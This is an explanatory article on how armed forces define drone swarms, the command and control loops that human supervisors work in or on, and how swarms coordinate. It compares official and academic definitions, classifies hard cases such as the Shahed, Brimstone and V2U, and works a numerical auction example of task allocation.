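# Military definitions of drone swarms and the role of human supervisors "on the loop"

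## Command, control and communications with uncrewed vehicles

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and that a person tasks as one unit. The vehicles may fly, drive or sail, though most military examples so far are small aircraft. Armed forces differ on how much coordination a swarm requires. They describe the person in charge as "in the loop" if the machines wait for approval before they act, "on the loop" if the machines act by themselves while the person watches and can stop them, and "out of the loop" if the machines act without supervision. Civil aviation authorities and commercial drone operators also use some of these terms, sometimes with different meanings.

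These terms build on three older ones, command, control and communications, often abbreviated as "C3". A flight by a single drone shows how they differ. Suppose that a battalion commander wants to know whether enemy vehicles have reached a bridge eight kilometres away, so she orders a reconnaissance flight. A crew of two sends up one aircraft; one flies it and the other points the camera. Their radio link carries steering and camera commands up to the aircraft, and video, position, fuel state and fault warnings down. The crew see four trucks at the bridge and tell the commander, who decides whether to keep the drone there, send it further or call it home.

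### Who orders, who steers and what the link carries

The commander's role is command, which the US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". The commander has this authority whether or not the drone is flying. The joint term "command and control" covers the exercise of both authority and direction over assigned forces, so it does little to distinguish the two words. *Command and Control Terms of Reference* (2022), by US Air Force Colonel Coleman, distinguishes them more simply, defining command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them.

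By that account, the commander commands the bridge flight, and the crew control the aircraft for her. Coleman adds that the "personnel or systems" that execute control often act on the commander's behalf without holding her authority. Because systems can execute control, a machine can take over some of it without being given command.

Control has a second meaning in the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, a doctrine manual first issued in 1996. There, control is feedback, the flow of information about the situation that returns to the commander and lets her adjust her orders. The manual contrasts this with the traditional view, in which command and control both flow from the top of an organisation to the bottom. In the bridge flight, the steering commands sent up the link are control in Coleman's sense, and the video sent back down is control in the Marine Corps' sense. Together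 they make a circuit, in which the next order depends on the reports that come back. People are referring to this circuit, or some part of it, when they place a person in, on or out of "the loop".

The U.S. Marine Corps also draws a comparison that fits drones well, though it probably wasn't written with them in mind. A pilot controls an aircraft, but a flight leader has little direct control over how the other pilots fly theirs. The leader tells them where to go, listens to their reports and changes the plan. Someone who directs ten drones at once is in roughly the same position, with software in place of the other pilots.

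Communications carry both halves of the circuit. A draft third edition of STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control stations, treats the aircraft, its payload and the data link as separate, and uses "air vehicle" to mean only the flying platform. The control station has two interfaces. One connects it to the headquarters' command systems and carries the commander's order to look at the bridge. The other carries messages between the station and the aircraft, including the crew's steering commands and messages for cameras, radar, radio relays and weapons. The standard also provides for a unit other than the aircraft's owner to operate the aircraft or just its payload, so a company close to the bridge could take over the camera while the original crew keep flying.

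The abbreviation "C3" adds communications to command and control, which is useful when describing uncrewed vehicles. A pilot whose radio fails can still fly, look around and go home, but a remotely flown drone that loses its link is cut off from its pilot. Coleman dislikes the abbreviation because every modern military function depends on communications, so he argues that the extra letter adds no information. His objection is reasonable for armed forces in general.

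### Three loops, one inside another

"Steering" covers several jobs that make very different demands on a person. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* divides the work of running an uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) into nested control loops. In each loop, a person or machine compares the actual state with the desired one, makes a correction and checks again.

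The innermost loop is guidance and motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight. If a gust drops the left wing, the pilot or the autopilot brings it back up. Aerodynamics governs this loop, so its corrections can't be delayed. The next loop out is navigation, which keeps the aircraft on its route, on time and away from no-fly zones and threats. For the bridge flight, that might mean going round an air-defence position and arriving before dark. The outermost loop is mission and payload management. Somebody watches the sensor data and decides what to do about it, which includes judging whether the four trucks are military, whether to wait for more and whether to look at the road behind them.

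Alongside these loops runs another for system health and status, in which a person or an automated system must monitor the fuel, engine and radio. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) draw this loop as a dashed line because an operator busy with other tasks attends to it only intermittently.

The loops are nested in this order because each one depends on those inside it. Once the aircraft has stalled, for example, even a good judgement about the trucks is useless. An inner loop can still work when an outer one fails, as when an aircraft flies level for hours along a useless route.

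This dependence also limits what a person can do. Flying by hand leaves little attention for navigation and the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US surveillance and strike drone, to violations of the order of priority among the loops. They give no count of these crashes, so their remark is more useful as an example of the problem than as evidence of how much it matters.

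### Remote piloting, automation and autonomy

Automation moves a person "outward" through the loops in a fairly exact sense. If an autopilot keeps the bridge drone level, the operator no longer works the innermost loop and can attend to the route. If the aircraft can also follow a list of waypoints, the operator sets the list, watches progress and spends most of the time on the camera picture. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the person gives a computer commands and receives feedback at intervals while the computer runs the process. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues held that every UAV in the US military inventory in 2007 already worked under some degree of supervisory control. They added that all of these aircraft had the technology to fly themselves, but that some organisations still insisted on a human "flying" them, which they called a cultural problem more than a technological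 one.

Remote piloting, automation and autonomy then differ in how many of the loops a person still works by hand.

| Loop | Remote piloting | Automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and motion | A person steers over the link | An autopilot flies | An autopilot flies |
| Navigation | A person picks the way during the flight | The aircraft follows a route that a person set | Software plans the route and changes it |
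| Mission and payload | A person points the camera and judges the picture | A person judges, perhaps with software that marks likely objects | A person sets a goal, and software works out how to reach it |

The last column follows *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It defines an autonomous system as one that can be given a goal and work out how to achieve it. Such a system plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues distinguish less sharply between autonomy and automation, writing of "increasing the autonomy" and "increasing levels of automation" as if they were much the same thing. Real aircraft seldom fit a single column.

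Labels such as "on the loop" seldom fit a whole system because the degree of automation can differ from loop to loop. In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, one person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Software did all of the flying and part of the navigation, and the researchers varied only the help that the operator received in the outermost loop. At the lowest setting, the operator read the strike schedule from a table of text. The second setting showed the schedule as a coloured timeline, and the third added warnings of busy stretches and a suggestion for relieving them. At the highest setting, the software armed and fired the weapons once preset conditions were satisfied, and the operator had up to 30 seconds beforehand to veto each step. The aircraft flew the same way throughout, but the operator's job ranged from giving every order to fire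 to catching the wrong ones in time. Earlier studies had given a whole system one overall level of automation, and Cummings and Mitchell objected that nobody could then tell which loop's automation had affected the results.

The same objection applies to any drone that its maker or critics call "autonomous", so it helps to ask which loop is automated. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy. Russia has come closest, with an attack drone called the V2U. Yet the same paper also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The cautious reading is that software now does part of the work in the outermost loop on some fielded drones, and that how much it does on the V2U is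 unsettled. Even that is a change since 2007, when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues wrote that automation could not in general make the decisions of that loop.

### The staffing problem

Taking the crew out of the aircraft protects them. When Iran shot down a US F-15E in April 2026, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. But an uncrewed flight does not need fewer people. The Predator and the smaller Shadow each required a crew of two, and by 2007 the US military was already looking for ways to let one operator control several aircraft.

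The war in Ukraine has made the ratio look worse. The typical weapon there is the first-person-view drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its nose camera. According to CSIS, hitting one target with one such drone takes three to six people. A typical strike mission has a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, says that even the smallest drone needs up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. The two counts roughly agree, but neither source explains its method and the second count seems to include maintenance, so both are better treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

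The number of people needed for each strike matters because drones are used on such a large scale. According to CSIS estimates, drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. If each strike takes three to six people and the teams share nobody, ten simultaneous strikes would occupy 30 to 60 people.

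The loops show which of those people software could replace. Cummings and Mitchell make full automation of the innermost loop a condition for one person controlling several aircraft, because nobody can hand-fly one while supervising the others. Automating that loop and the navigation loop removes the need for a pilot per drone, but an engineer still has to fit the explosive, and a commander is needed as long as a person has to decide on the attack. Some headline ratios of drones to operators therefore overstate the saving in people. The Straits Times describes a first success for the Ukrainian firm Swarmer, reported in September 2025, in which a single operator controlled one scout and two bombers, found a target with the scout and left the bombers to engage it automatically. Three drones per operator is a real change from one pilot per drone, but it does not mean that a third of a person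 now does the work of six, because the ratio leaves out whoever armed the bombers and whoever authorised the mission.

Jamming is another reason to move people to the outer control loops. CSIS calls the radio link a "tether" because most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats need it continuously to move, navigate, identify targets and fire. Electronic warfare, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut the link, and most of these machines then crash or drift off course, though CSIS gives no figure for the losses. Any control loop that depends on the link stops when the link is cut. If a person steers the bridge drone by hand, jamming breaks the innermost loop and the drone comes down. If the autopilot and the route are on board, the drone flies on, and the crew lose only the picture it sends back and the ability to change its orders.

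A person who supervises many aircraft instead of flying one by hand needs a tool to direct them. CSIS distinguishes autonomy on board the vehicle from orchestration software, a layer above it that assigns tasks, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and shows where each drone is and whose it is. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas, and it gained applications one at a time as front-line units asked for them. Such software can send tasks to hundreds of machines, whether or not they communicate with each other.

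The number of drones per operator does not settle what makes many drones one unit or what the person in charge still decides. One operator with ten drones may give ten sets of instructions in turn, or a single instruction that the drones divide among themselves. An operator who no longer flies or navigates may still choose every target, approve targets that software proposes, or only watch and be ready to stop the drones. Armed forces use the word "swarm" to answer the first question and phrases such as "on the loop" to answer the second.

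## What armed forces mean by a swarm

In military writing, "swarming" is a way of fighting in which many dispersed units converge on an opponent from several directions. It overlaps less with drone swarms than the name suggests. Mounted archers swarmed long before radio existed, and a group of drones can coordinate over a forest fire without converging on any opponent. Swarming requires a lot of communication, which helps explain why armed forces became interested in machines that could do it.

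### Swarming as a way of fighting

In *Swarming and the future of conflict*, a 2000 RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Defense, Arquilla and Ronfeldt defined swarming as "the systematic pulsing of force and/or fire by dispersed, internetted units" that strikes an adversary from all directions at once. "Pulsing" means that the units repeatedly come together, strike and scatter. In a swarm of force, the units themselves close in, while in a swarm of fire only their arrows, shells or missiles do, so the units can stay far apart. The attackers don't have to encircle the adversary, as long as they can strike from wherever they choose.

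Arquilla and Ronfeldt placed swarming last in a sequence of four forms of combat, each of which needs more information than the one before. In a melee, everyone fights for himself, and shouting and waving are the only signals. Massing puts fighters into tight formations, such as the Greek phalanx, and depends on drill, written orders and signals such as flags. In manoeuvre, a commander splits the army into several units, so that some can hold the enemy while others attack one small part of it with superior numbers. These units may be out of sight of each other and need to exchange messages, which the telegraph and the radio made much easier. Swarming multiplies the number of units and has them all strike together, so it needs the most communication.

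The sequence works better as a ranking of communication needs than as a timeline because, as Arquilla and Ronfeldt accepted, the older forms persist. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, for example, German bombers arrived in massed formations and British fighters swarmed at them from airfields scattered across south-eastern England. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also warned that a force swarming at close quarters "may often skitter along on the chaotic edge of an uncontrolled melee". Units that lose touch with each other are no longer swarming, even if they attack from many directions.

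Arquilla and Ronfeldt also sketched an army that could fight this way. Its basic units would be "pods", each about the size of a platoon (a few dozen soldiers), and several pods would form a "cluster" about the size of a company. Many of the formations above company level would disappear. In a traditional army, a platoon that spots an opening reports it upwards and waits for an order. The pods would instead share what they saw with each other, and each would have "topsight", or knowledge of much of what was happening across the campaign. The commander would still set the aim, but the pods would decide much of how and when to strike. Drones were a minor part of this plan. Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought that the necessary tools, including uncrewed aircraft, guided weapons and advanced communications, already existed in 2000, and that the difficult part was reorganising the people.

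Edwards (2000), in *Swarming on the Battlefield*, a companion study, looked for the same pattern in military history. He counted a case as swarming only if five or more units with some freedom to act on their own attacked one target force from most directions, and only if they had planned to do so from the start. The last condition matters because armies have always tried to encircle their enemies. Edwards left out the German armoured encirclements of the Second World War because the divisions usually began by massing to break through the line. He also left out sieges, which involve little manoeuvre.

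Five of his ten cases involve horse archers, from the Scythians who fought Alexander the Great in 329 BC to the Mongols who invaded eastern Europe in the thirteenth century. The other five are the Woodland Indians' defeat of a US Army force in 1791, Napoleon's Ulm campaign of 1805, the Boer victory over the British at Majuba Hill in 1881, the German U-boat campaign in the Atlantic, and the battle between Somali fighters and US commandos in Mogadishu in 1993.

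The Battle of Carrhae in 53 BC shows the pattern. Marcus Crassus led a Roman army of 39,000, mostly heavy infantry, against the Parthians, who fought on horseback. At first he marched along the Euphrates, where boats could supply him and the enemy could not surround him. Then a scout persuaded him to pursue the Parthians into the open plain. The Romans formed a hollow square, and the Parthian archers surrounded it and shot into it from a distance. When the Romans charged, the horsemen rode away, still shooting. The Romans could not wait for the arrows to run out, because camel trains kept bringing more.

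Crassus sent his son with 6,000 men to pin the archers down. The archers pretended to flee, drew the 6,000 away from the square, surrounded them and wiped them out. The attack on the main body stopped only at nightfall. About 5,000 Romans eventually got home, the Parthians captured 10,000, and the rest died.

The Parthians managed this without long-distance communication because they could see each other. Edwards calls their method a "massed swarm", in which an army starts as one body, breaks up and then converges on the enemy. In a "dispersed swarm", the units start far apart and never form a single body. Guerrillas often fight this way, and Edwards thought it would suit future armies better because modern weapons make any large concentration of troops an easy target. A dispersed swarm is also harder to coordinate. U-boats spread out to search the Atlantic for convoys and could not gather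 around one just by watching each other.

Across the ten cases, Edwards found three advantages that went with success: being hard to catch or find, having a longer range than the enemy, and knowing more about the situation than the enemy did. Longer range seemed to matter least. He cautioned that the cases were a chosen sample and that each battle had many possible causes. Crassus, for example, may have lost because horse archers outmatched infantry or because he was a poor general. Swarms also lost some battles. Alexander once sent cavalry forward as bait, let the Scythians circle it, and then trapped them with light infantry and more cavalry, killing over 1,000.

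By September 2003, Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought the word was losing this broader meaning. In *Swarming* (2003), a commentary in Aviation Week & Space Technology, they complained that some circles viewed swarming "narrowly, as a specialty notion" and associated it mainly with autonomous, AI-driven systems. Their own recent example was Afghanistan in 2001, where slightly more than 300 US special forces soldiers, in contact with each other and with aircraft, had quickly toppled the Taliban. They called the leadership style behind such operations "command and decontrol". By their standard, an army with thousands of intelligent drones would not be swarming if its units still waited for orders from above.

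### How armed forces define a swarm of machines

The complaint had little effect on how people write about drones, partly because swarming suits machines better than soldiers. In *Unleash the Swarm*, Scharre (2015), a former US Army infantryman then at a Washington think tank, concluded that swarming was a difficult tactic for people and an ideal one for robots. He pointed out that the members of a swarm must pass on and process information quickly, and that their commander must be willing to lose some of them, since a larger force can overwhelm any member that becomes isolated.

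Scharre also argued that "a deluge is not a swarm". Drones can overwhelm a defence by numbers alone, but he calls them a swarm only when they coordinate and adapt their movements so that a coherent whole emerges, as wolves do in a pack.

Official wording is usually looser. The U.S. Air Force's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (SUAS) Flight Plan*, unveiled in May 2016 (The Washington Times, 2016), defines a swarm as a group of autonomous, networked small drones "operating collaboratively to achieve common objectives with an operator on or in the loop". Two aircraft are enough to form a swarm. The network is essential because it lets the drones share what they sense and assigns each task to the aircraft best positioned and equipped for it.

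The Air Force contrasts swarming with "teaming", in which the operators cooperate, and with the "loyal wingman", a drone that works under a lead aircraft. Ten pilots who each fly one drone and talk to each other would therefore be a team. The Air Force's definition also requires supervision, so an unsupervised group of drones would not qualify as a swarm, however well they coordinated.

The U.S. Army (2019) defined swarming as a method of operations in which "multiple autonomous systems act as a cohesive unit, actively coordinating their actions". The definition comes from a news article about an Army research centre, not from doctrine, so it isn't binding. In the same article, an engineer at the centre describes a move from steering robots remotely to commanding them.

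In September 2026, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced the results of a drone swarm project without formally defining a swarm. The announcement's closest thing to a definition comes from Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters, who describes "true swarms" as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". He emphasises how people command the robots, whereas the US Army emphasises how the robots behave.

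NATO had no official definition of a swarm in July 2022, though a working group hoped to agree on a proposal by that autumn. In *Defining the Swarm* (2022), Haider and Schmidt, two German officers at NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, proposed their own definition, "a formation of multiple entities, which display coordinated behaviour towards an objective". They chose "display" because an observer can see how a group moves but not what makes it move that way. Their wording covers drones that follow a shared algorithm, drones that take orders from a central computer and, at least in principle, drones that each have a human pilot.

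The widest American definition comes from outside the armed forces, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), which deals mainly with civilian use, describes the coordination of "at least three and up to thousands of drones" with limited need for human attention. GAO counts drone light shows as swarms, and it includes drones that fly preset paths, drones that take instructions from a ground station or a lead drone, and drones that communicate and decide among themselves.

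These documents show how several parts of the American, British and NATO defence establishments use the word "swarm", but they don't establish a common international meaning. None is US joint doctrine, which would apply across the services, and none comes from China's armed forces.

The definitions can be compared on five criteria: the number of vehicles, communication between members, decisions made within the group, emergent behaviour, and tasking as one unit. Behaviour is emergent when the group does something that nobody told any single member to do.

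| Source | Number | Communication between members | Decisions made within the group | Emergent behaviour | Tasking as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2015 | No minimum | Yes, direct or implicit | Implied | Yes | Yes, for robots |
| U.S. Air Force, 2016 | Two or more | Yes, over a network | Implied | Not required | Implied, but single aircraft may get their own tasks |
| U.S. Army, 2019 | "Multiple" | Implied | Not stated | Not required | Implied |
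| Haider and Schmidt, 2022 | More than one | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required, though the group has an objective |
| GAO, 2023 | Three or more | Only in some forms | Not required | Only in advanced forms | Implied |
| British Army, in Dstl's announcement, 2026 | No minimum | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The number of drones does little to define a swarm, since none of the definitions requires more than three. In most of them, the members coordinate with each other and a person can treat the group as one thing. The definitions differ mainly on what counts as coordination and where it has to happen.

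Suppose an operator sends ten drones against ten trucks and one drone crashes on the way. If each drone has a preset target, the other nine continue to their own targets and one truck survives. If a computer on the ground assigns the targets, it may detect the loss and redirect another drone. If the drones share their positions and tasks with each other, another drone may take over the lost drone's target, even with no link to the ground. GAO would call the group a swarm in all three cases. The Air Force's definition excludes the drones with preset targets and clearly fits only those that share their tasks.

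Emergence is the most demanding of the five criteria, and probably the least useful to an army. Scharre explains it with ants. Each ant leaves a scent trail as it carries food back to the nest. Ants on the shortest route get back sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants, until the whole colony uses that route even though no ant has compared it with the others. Drones can follow similar rules, but a commander cares whether they do the job, and may well prefer a group whose behaviour someone planned. Emergence is also hard to verify from outside, since a central computer could produce the same movements.

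### Hard cases

Many systems that people call swarms meet only some of the criteria. In the more contested cases, whether a system counts as a swarm usually depends on whether its members communicate.

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, is the most familiar example of a deluge. In its basic form, it flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch. Hundreds launched together may look like a swarm to an air-defence crew, but if the drones only fly to their preset coordinates, the planners did the coordinating, and the others do not respond when one is hit. Such a launch is not a swarm by Scharre's standard or the Air Force's, but it could be by GAO's, which includes preset flight paths as long as the drones carry out a mission cooperatively.

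It's hard to tell from the ground whether the drones in a launch exchange data, and one version of the Shahed may differ from another. Haider and Schmidt advise treating any group that seems to operate together as a swarm "unless proven otherwise". That is reasonable advice for someone who has to shoot the drones down, but it doesn't help establish what the attacker's technology can do. It is also unclear whether swarms were used in a Ukrainian attack that Russian military commentators described in March 2026, with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times says only that they may have played a role.

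Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, is harder to classify. Crews can fire it in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next-highest, and so on. The Straits Times treats this as a version of the simplest kind of swarming, in which the members only make sure that they don't all choose the same target.

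Missiles could do this without communicating. If each one stores its place in the queue and ranks the targets by the same rule, they will spread themselves across the targets. But if the first missile misses, the second receives no information about the miss. The Straits Times doesn't report whether Brimstones exchange anything in flight, which would determine whether they count as a swarm under the Air Force's definition. The salvo qualifies under Haider and Schmidt's definition because its members display coordinated behaviour.

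It is also unclear whether a discussion of drone swarms should include missiles. The Air Force acknowledged in its 2016 plan that small drones and guided munitions were becoming hard to distinguish. It cited its Miniature Air Launched Decoy, which it classifies as a munition.

Russia's V2U attack drones also work through a queue of targets, but each drone can react to the one ahead of it. The drones have wings of different colours. For example, a red drone takes the highest-priority target and an orange one takes the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. Whether this is a swarm depends on whether watching counts as communicating. Scharre would probably say it does, since he accepts implicit communication as well as direct messages. The Air Force requires a network that connects the drones, and coloured wings would meet that requirement only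 under a loose reading.

The V2U does better at making decisions within the group than many systems with radios, because each drone works out for itself whether the one ahead has missed. But a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may go out of turn, and the drones behind may then follow it to the wrong targets. This is arguably emergent behaviour, though unwanted, since nobody told the group to do it. The published description doesn't establish how well the colour scheme works in combat or whether the drones also have a radio link between them.

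Radio can do the same job without anyone having to stay in view. According to Lorenz Meier, head of the US-based company Auterion, drones with its Nemyx software communicate so that they can attack targets in order of priority, and if one goes down, another automatically takes over its target. A group that works this way would satisfy every definition in the table except perhaps Scharre's. However, Meier's company makes the software, and the Straits Times says only that the capability may already be in use in Ukraine.

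Israel's use of drones in Gaza in 2021 is harder to judge than any of these. The Straits Times calls it the first use of a drone swarm in combat and says the Israel Defense Forces used the swarm to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another. Communication distinguishes a swarm from several drones searching the same area, so the public evidence does not show that the claim is right, though it may well be.

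For two Ukrainian systems and the British test bed, the more important criterion is that the drones are tasked as one unit. Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, handles communication, navigation and route planning for first-person-view drones. The drones find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio. The operator identifies targets and tells the drones to strike, but doesn't fly them.

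The account of Pasika omits how each drone gets its target. If the operator marks five vehicles and the drones divide them among themselves, the operator has given one task to one unit. If the operator picks a drone for each vehicle, Pasika is closer to a convenient way of controlling separate drones. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Samosud told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. This is evidence that Pasika is useful, but it doesn't show how targets are assigned, because the system would be useful under either arrangement.

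Swarmer's group of one scout and two bombers passes this test more easily, because the bombers engage whatever target the operator finds through the scout. Three vehicles just meet GAO's minimum but fall short of the five units that Edwards required for a swarming attack. It's less clear how much the drones decide for themselves. The bombers might settle between them which attacks first, or each might simply receive the target's position and fly there. The company says it has since tested up to 25 drones, but a bigger group could work either way.

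The British test bed consists of eight uncrewed aircraft, and the Army had experimented with it for eight weeks by September 2026. Two industry groups built competing versions, one led by BlueBear, which belongs to the Swedish company Saab, and the other by Applied Intuition. Dstl describes the demonstrations as "collective control", which fits Brigadier Sheldon's idea of robots that people command as a group, so the test bed is a swarm by the Army's own wording. Dstl has not said what data the aircraft exchange, how much they decide without a ground station, or how many people supervise them, and its announcement gives no measure of their performance. The test bed might also meet Scharre's definition, but Dstl has not published enough to show that it does.

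### Procurement and claims of a "first"

A vague definition of "swarm" causes problems in contracts. Haider and Schmidt explain that it is hard to write one definition for everyone because different people need different information. A commander who will use a swarm needs to know what it can do, how to command it and how much human involvement it needs, partly because its use must comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A developer needs to know how much autonomy to build. A defender mainly needs to know how many vehicles are coming and how they behave.

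They define "swarm" broadly and place narrower terms, such as "autonomous swarm", under it. This keeps the alliance's vocabulary tidy, but a buyer learns very little from the word "swarm" alone. Eight drones flying carefully timed preset routes would meet the definition. If an army bought them expecting drones that cover for each other after losses, it would have the wrong product, and the supplier could fairly say that it had delivered a swarm. A buyer would be safer writing its criteria into the contract and testing them, for instance by switching off one aircraft in flight and then cutting the link to the ground.

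Some drone labels are more precise than "swarm". In NATO's terminology, a "remotely piloted aircraft" is one whose pilot is trained and certified to the same standard as the pilot of a crewed aircraft, so a buyer can infer something about staffing from the name alone. The US Air Force found that classification also affects budgets. It saw merit in treating expendable small drones as munitions, because the services buy and train for both in similar ways. But it warned that drones that carry out strikes and coordinate with other forces need more training than munitions usually get. Britain will have to settle similar questions fairly soon, since Dstl expects the Army's further trials in 2026 and 2027 to help shape procurement decisions.

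Vague wording also makes promises hard to check. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, said that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on drone swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of the year. Ukraine met that target by September if Swarmer's three drones count as a swarm. But some Ukrainian analysts thought in early 2026 that a swarm of tens of drones sharing data over a common network was still two or three years away.

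Claims about the first drone swarm have the same weakness. Calling Israel's 2021 operation the first combat drone swarm assumes that its drones coordinated and that no earlier weapon did. If a Brimstone salvo counts as a swarm, the claim is true only if nobody fired one in combat before 2021. Anyone who excludes Brimstone because its missiles may not communicate should also ask for evidence that the Israeli drones did.

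Dstl worded its claim more carefully, saying it had delivered the UK's first "high technology readiness, collective control swarming drone demonstrations". "High technology readiness" excludes early laboratory work, and "collective control" presumably excludes groups in which an operator handles each aircraft separately. These qualifications probably make the claim easier to defend, but they also make it much narrower than a claim to have built Britain's first drone swarm.

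## How a swarm coordinates, takes orders and copes with lost links

When a person gives a swarm a single order, something has to turn it into a separate job for each aircraft. The methods for doing this need different amounts of communication and leave the supervisor in very different positions when the radio fails.

### Four command models

Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) ranks ways to coordinate a swarm from the most centralised to the least. Under central control, every member reports to one planner, which receives the human order and sends each member its own task. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares this to air traffic control, where the control centre does all the coordination and pilots carry out its instructions. The planner needs a working two-way link to every member. It can give a crashed aircraft's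 task to another aircraft, but if the planner fails, no member gets new tasks.

UNIDIR assumes that the planner is one of the drones and suggests that, if it is lost, the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest could replace it. The replacement must carry the necessary software, and the remaining drones must agree that the planner is lost. If the planner has only lost contact with half of the group, that half may choose a second planner while the first is still giving orders.

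In a hierarchy, a human sends orders to one or more leaders, each of which directs a squad of drones. Members need a link only to their own leader, and losing a leader cuts off one squad until another drone takes over. UNIDIR recommends this model when a swarm is too large for one controller, but also reports that it works best in small groups because orders take time to pass down. The delay depends mainly on the number of layers. If every controller directs ten others, three layers are enough for a thousand drones, so size alone need not rule out the model.

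Coordination by consensus has no leader. The supervisor sends the order to the whole group, and the members vote or bid until they agree on who does what. Scharre thinks this model suits low-bandwidth links because the members exchange bids instead of everything they have sensed. If a member crashes, the others can bid for its tasks. A broken link can cause a subtler problem, in which two members each conclude that they won the same task.

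Emergent coordination needs no agreement among members, because each one only reacts to its neighbours. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, proposes rules taken from a computer model of flocking birds: avoid collisions, match the neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. Humans give orders by adjusting the settings of these rules, before launch or during the flight. Members that can see each other need no radio between them, so jamming can't break up the group, though fog or darkness might. Losing one member matters little because no other member depends on it in particular. The drawback, as Scharre points out, is that nobody can reliably predict what each drone will do.

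UNIDIR describes a more predictable approach, in which each drone carries a library of programmed behaviours and the operator selects one. This works until no behaviour in the library fits the situation. More generally, UNIDIR finds that the models that best survive losses tend to be harder to predict. It based this finding on published literature, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts, because its researchers had no operational military swarms to measure.

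An order can also set limits instead of tasks. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, it asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to specify a "box" of airspace instead. A box works with all four models, and it still applies when nobody can reach the drones.

### Dividing six search areas among four aircraft

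A numerical example shows the difference between bidding and central planning. Four unarmed aircraft have to search six areas along a flooded river for stranded people. The aircraft and areas all lie on one line. Aircraft A, B, C and D start at kilometres 5, 18, 34 and 50, and areas 1 to 6 are at kilometres 7, 13, 24, 37, 49 and 55. The supervisor sends all four aircraft the list of areas and lets them divide it among themselves.

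In each round, every aircraft bids on every free area. Its bid is the extra distance it would have to fly to add that area to its route, ignoring the flight home and the search inside the area. The lowest bid wins one area, and then they all bid again. These are the opening bids, in kilometres:

| Aircraft | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Area 5 | Area 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 19 | 32 | 44 | 50 |
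| B | 11 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 31 | 37 |
| C | 27 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| D | 43 | 37 | 26 | 13 | 1 | 5 |

D wins area 5 with the lowest bid, 1 km. Its bid for area 6 then rises from 5 km to 6 km, because it now has to fly to area 5 and then turn back. A wins area 1 for 2 km, C wins area 4 for 3 km, B wins area 2 for 5 km and D wins area 6 for 6 km. Only area 3 is left. B started 6 km away from it but now also has to visit area 2, so it bids 11 km. B wins because C bids 13 km, A bids 17 km and D bids 29 km.

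A central planner compares whole plans instead of single bids. There are 4⁶, or 4,096, ways to give six areas to four aircraft, few enough for a computer to check them all. The best plan is the same as the auction's result except that A searches area 2.

| Aircraft | Areas after bidding | Distance | Areas from the planner | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 km | 1, 2 | 8 km |
| B | 2, 3 | 16 km | 3 | 6 km |
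| C | 4 | 3 km | 4 | 3 km |
| D | 5, 6 | 7 km | 5, 6 | 7 km |
| Total | | 28 km | | 24 km |

The auction went wrong when B beat A to area 2 by one kilometre. The bids did not reflect the much longer flight this would require to cover area 3. The total distance is only 17 per cent longer than it could be, but the longest route is twice as long, so the search takes about twice as long if the aircraft fly at the same speed. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, report that auctions of this type keep the total distance within a fixed multiple of the best possible total when the terrain is known. Their guarantee is for total distance, so it is less useful for limiting how long someone on a roof in area 3 has to wait.

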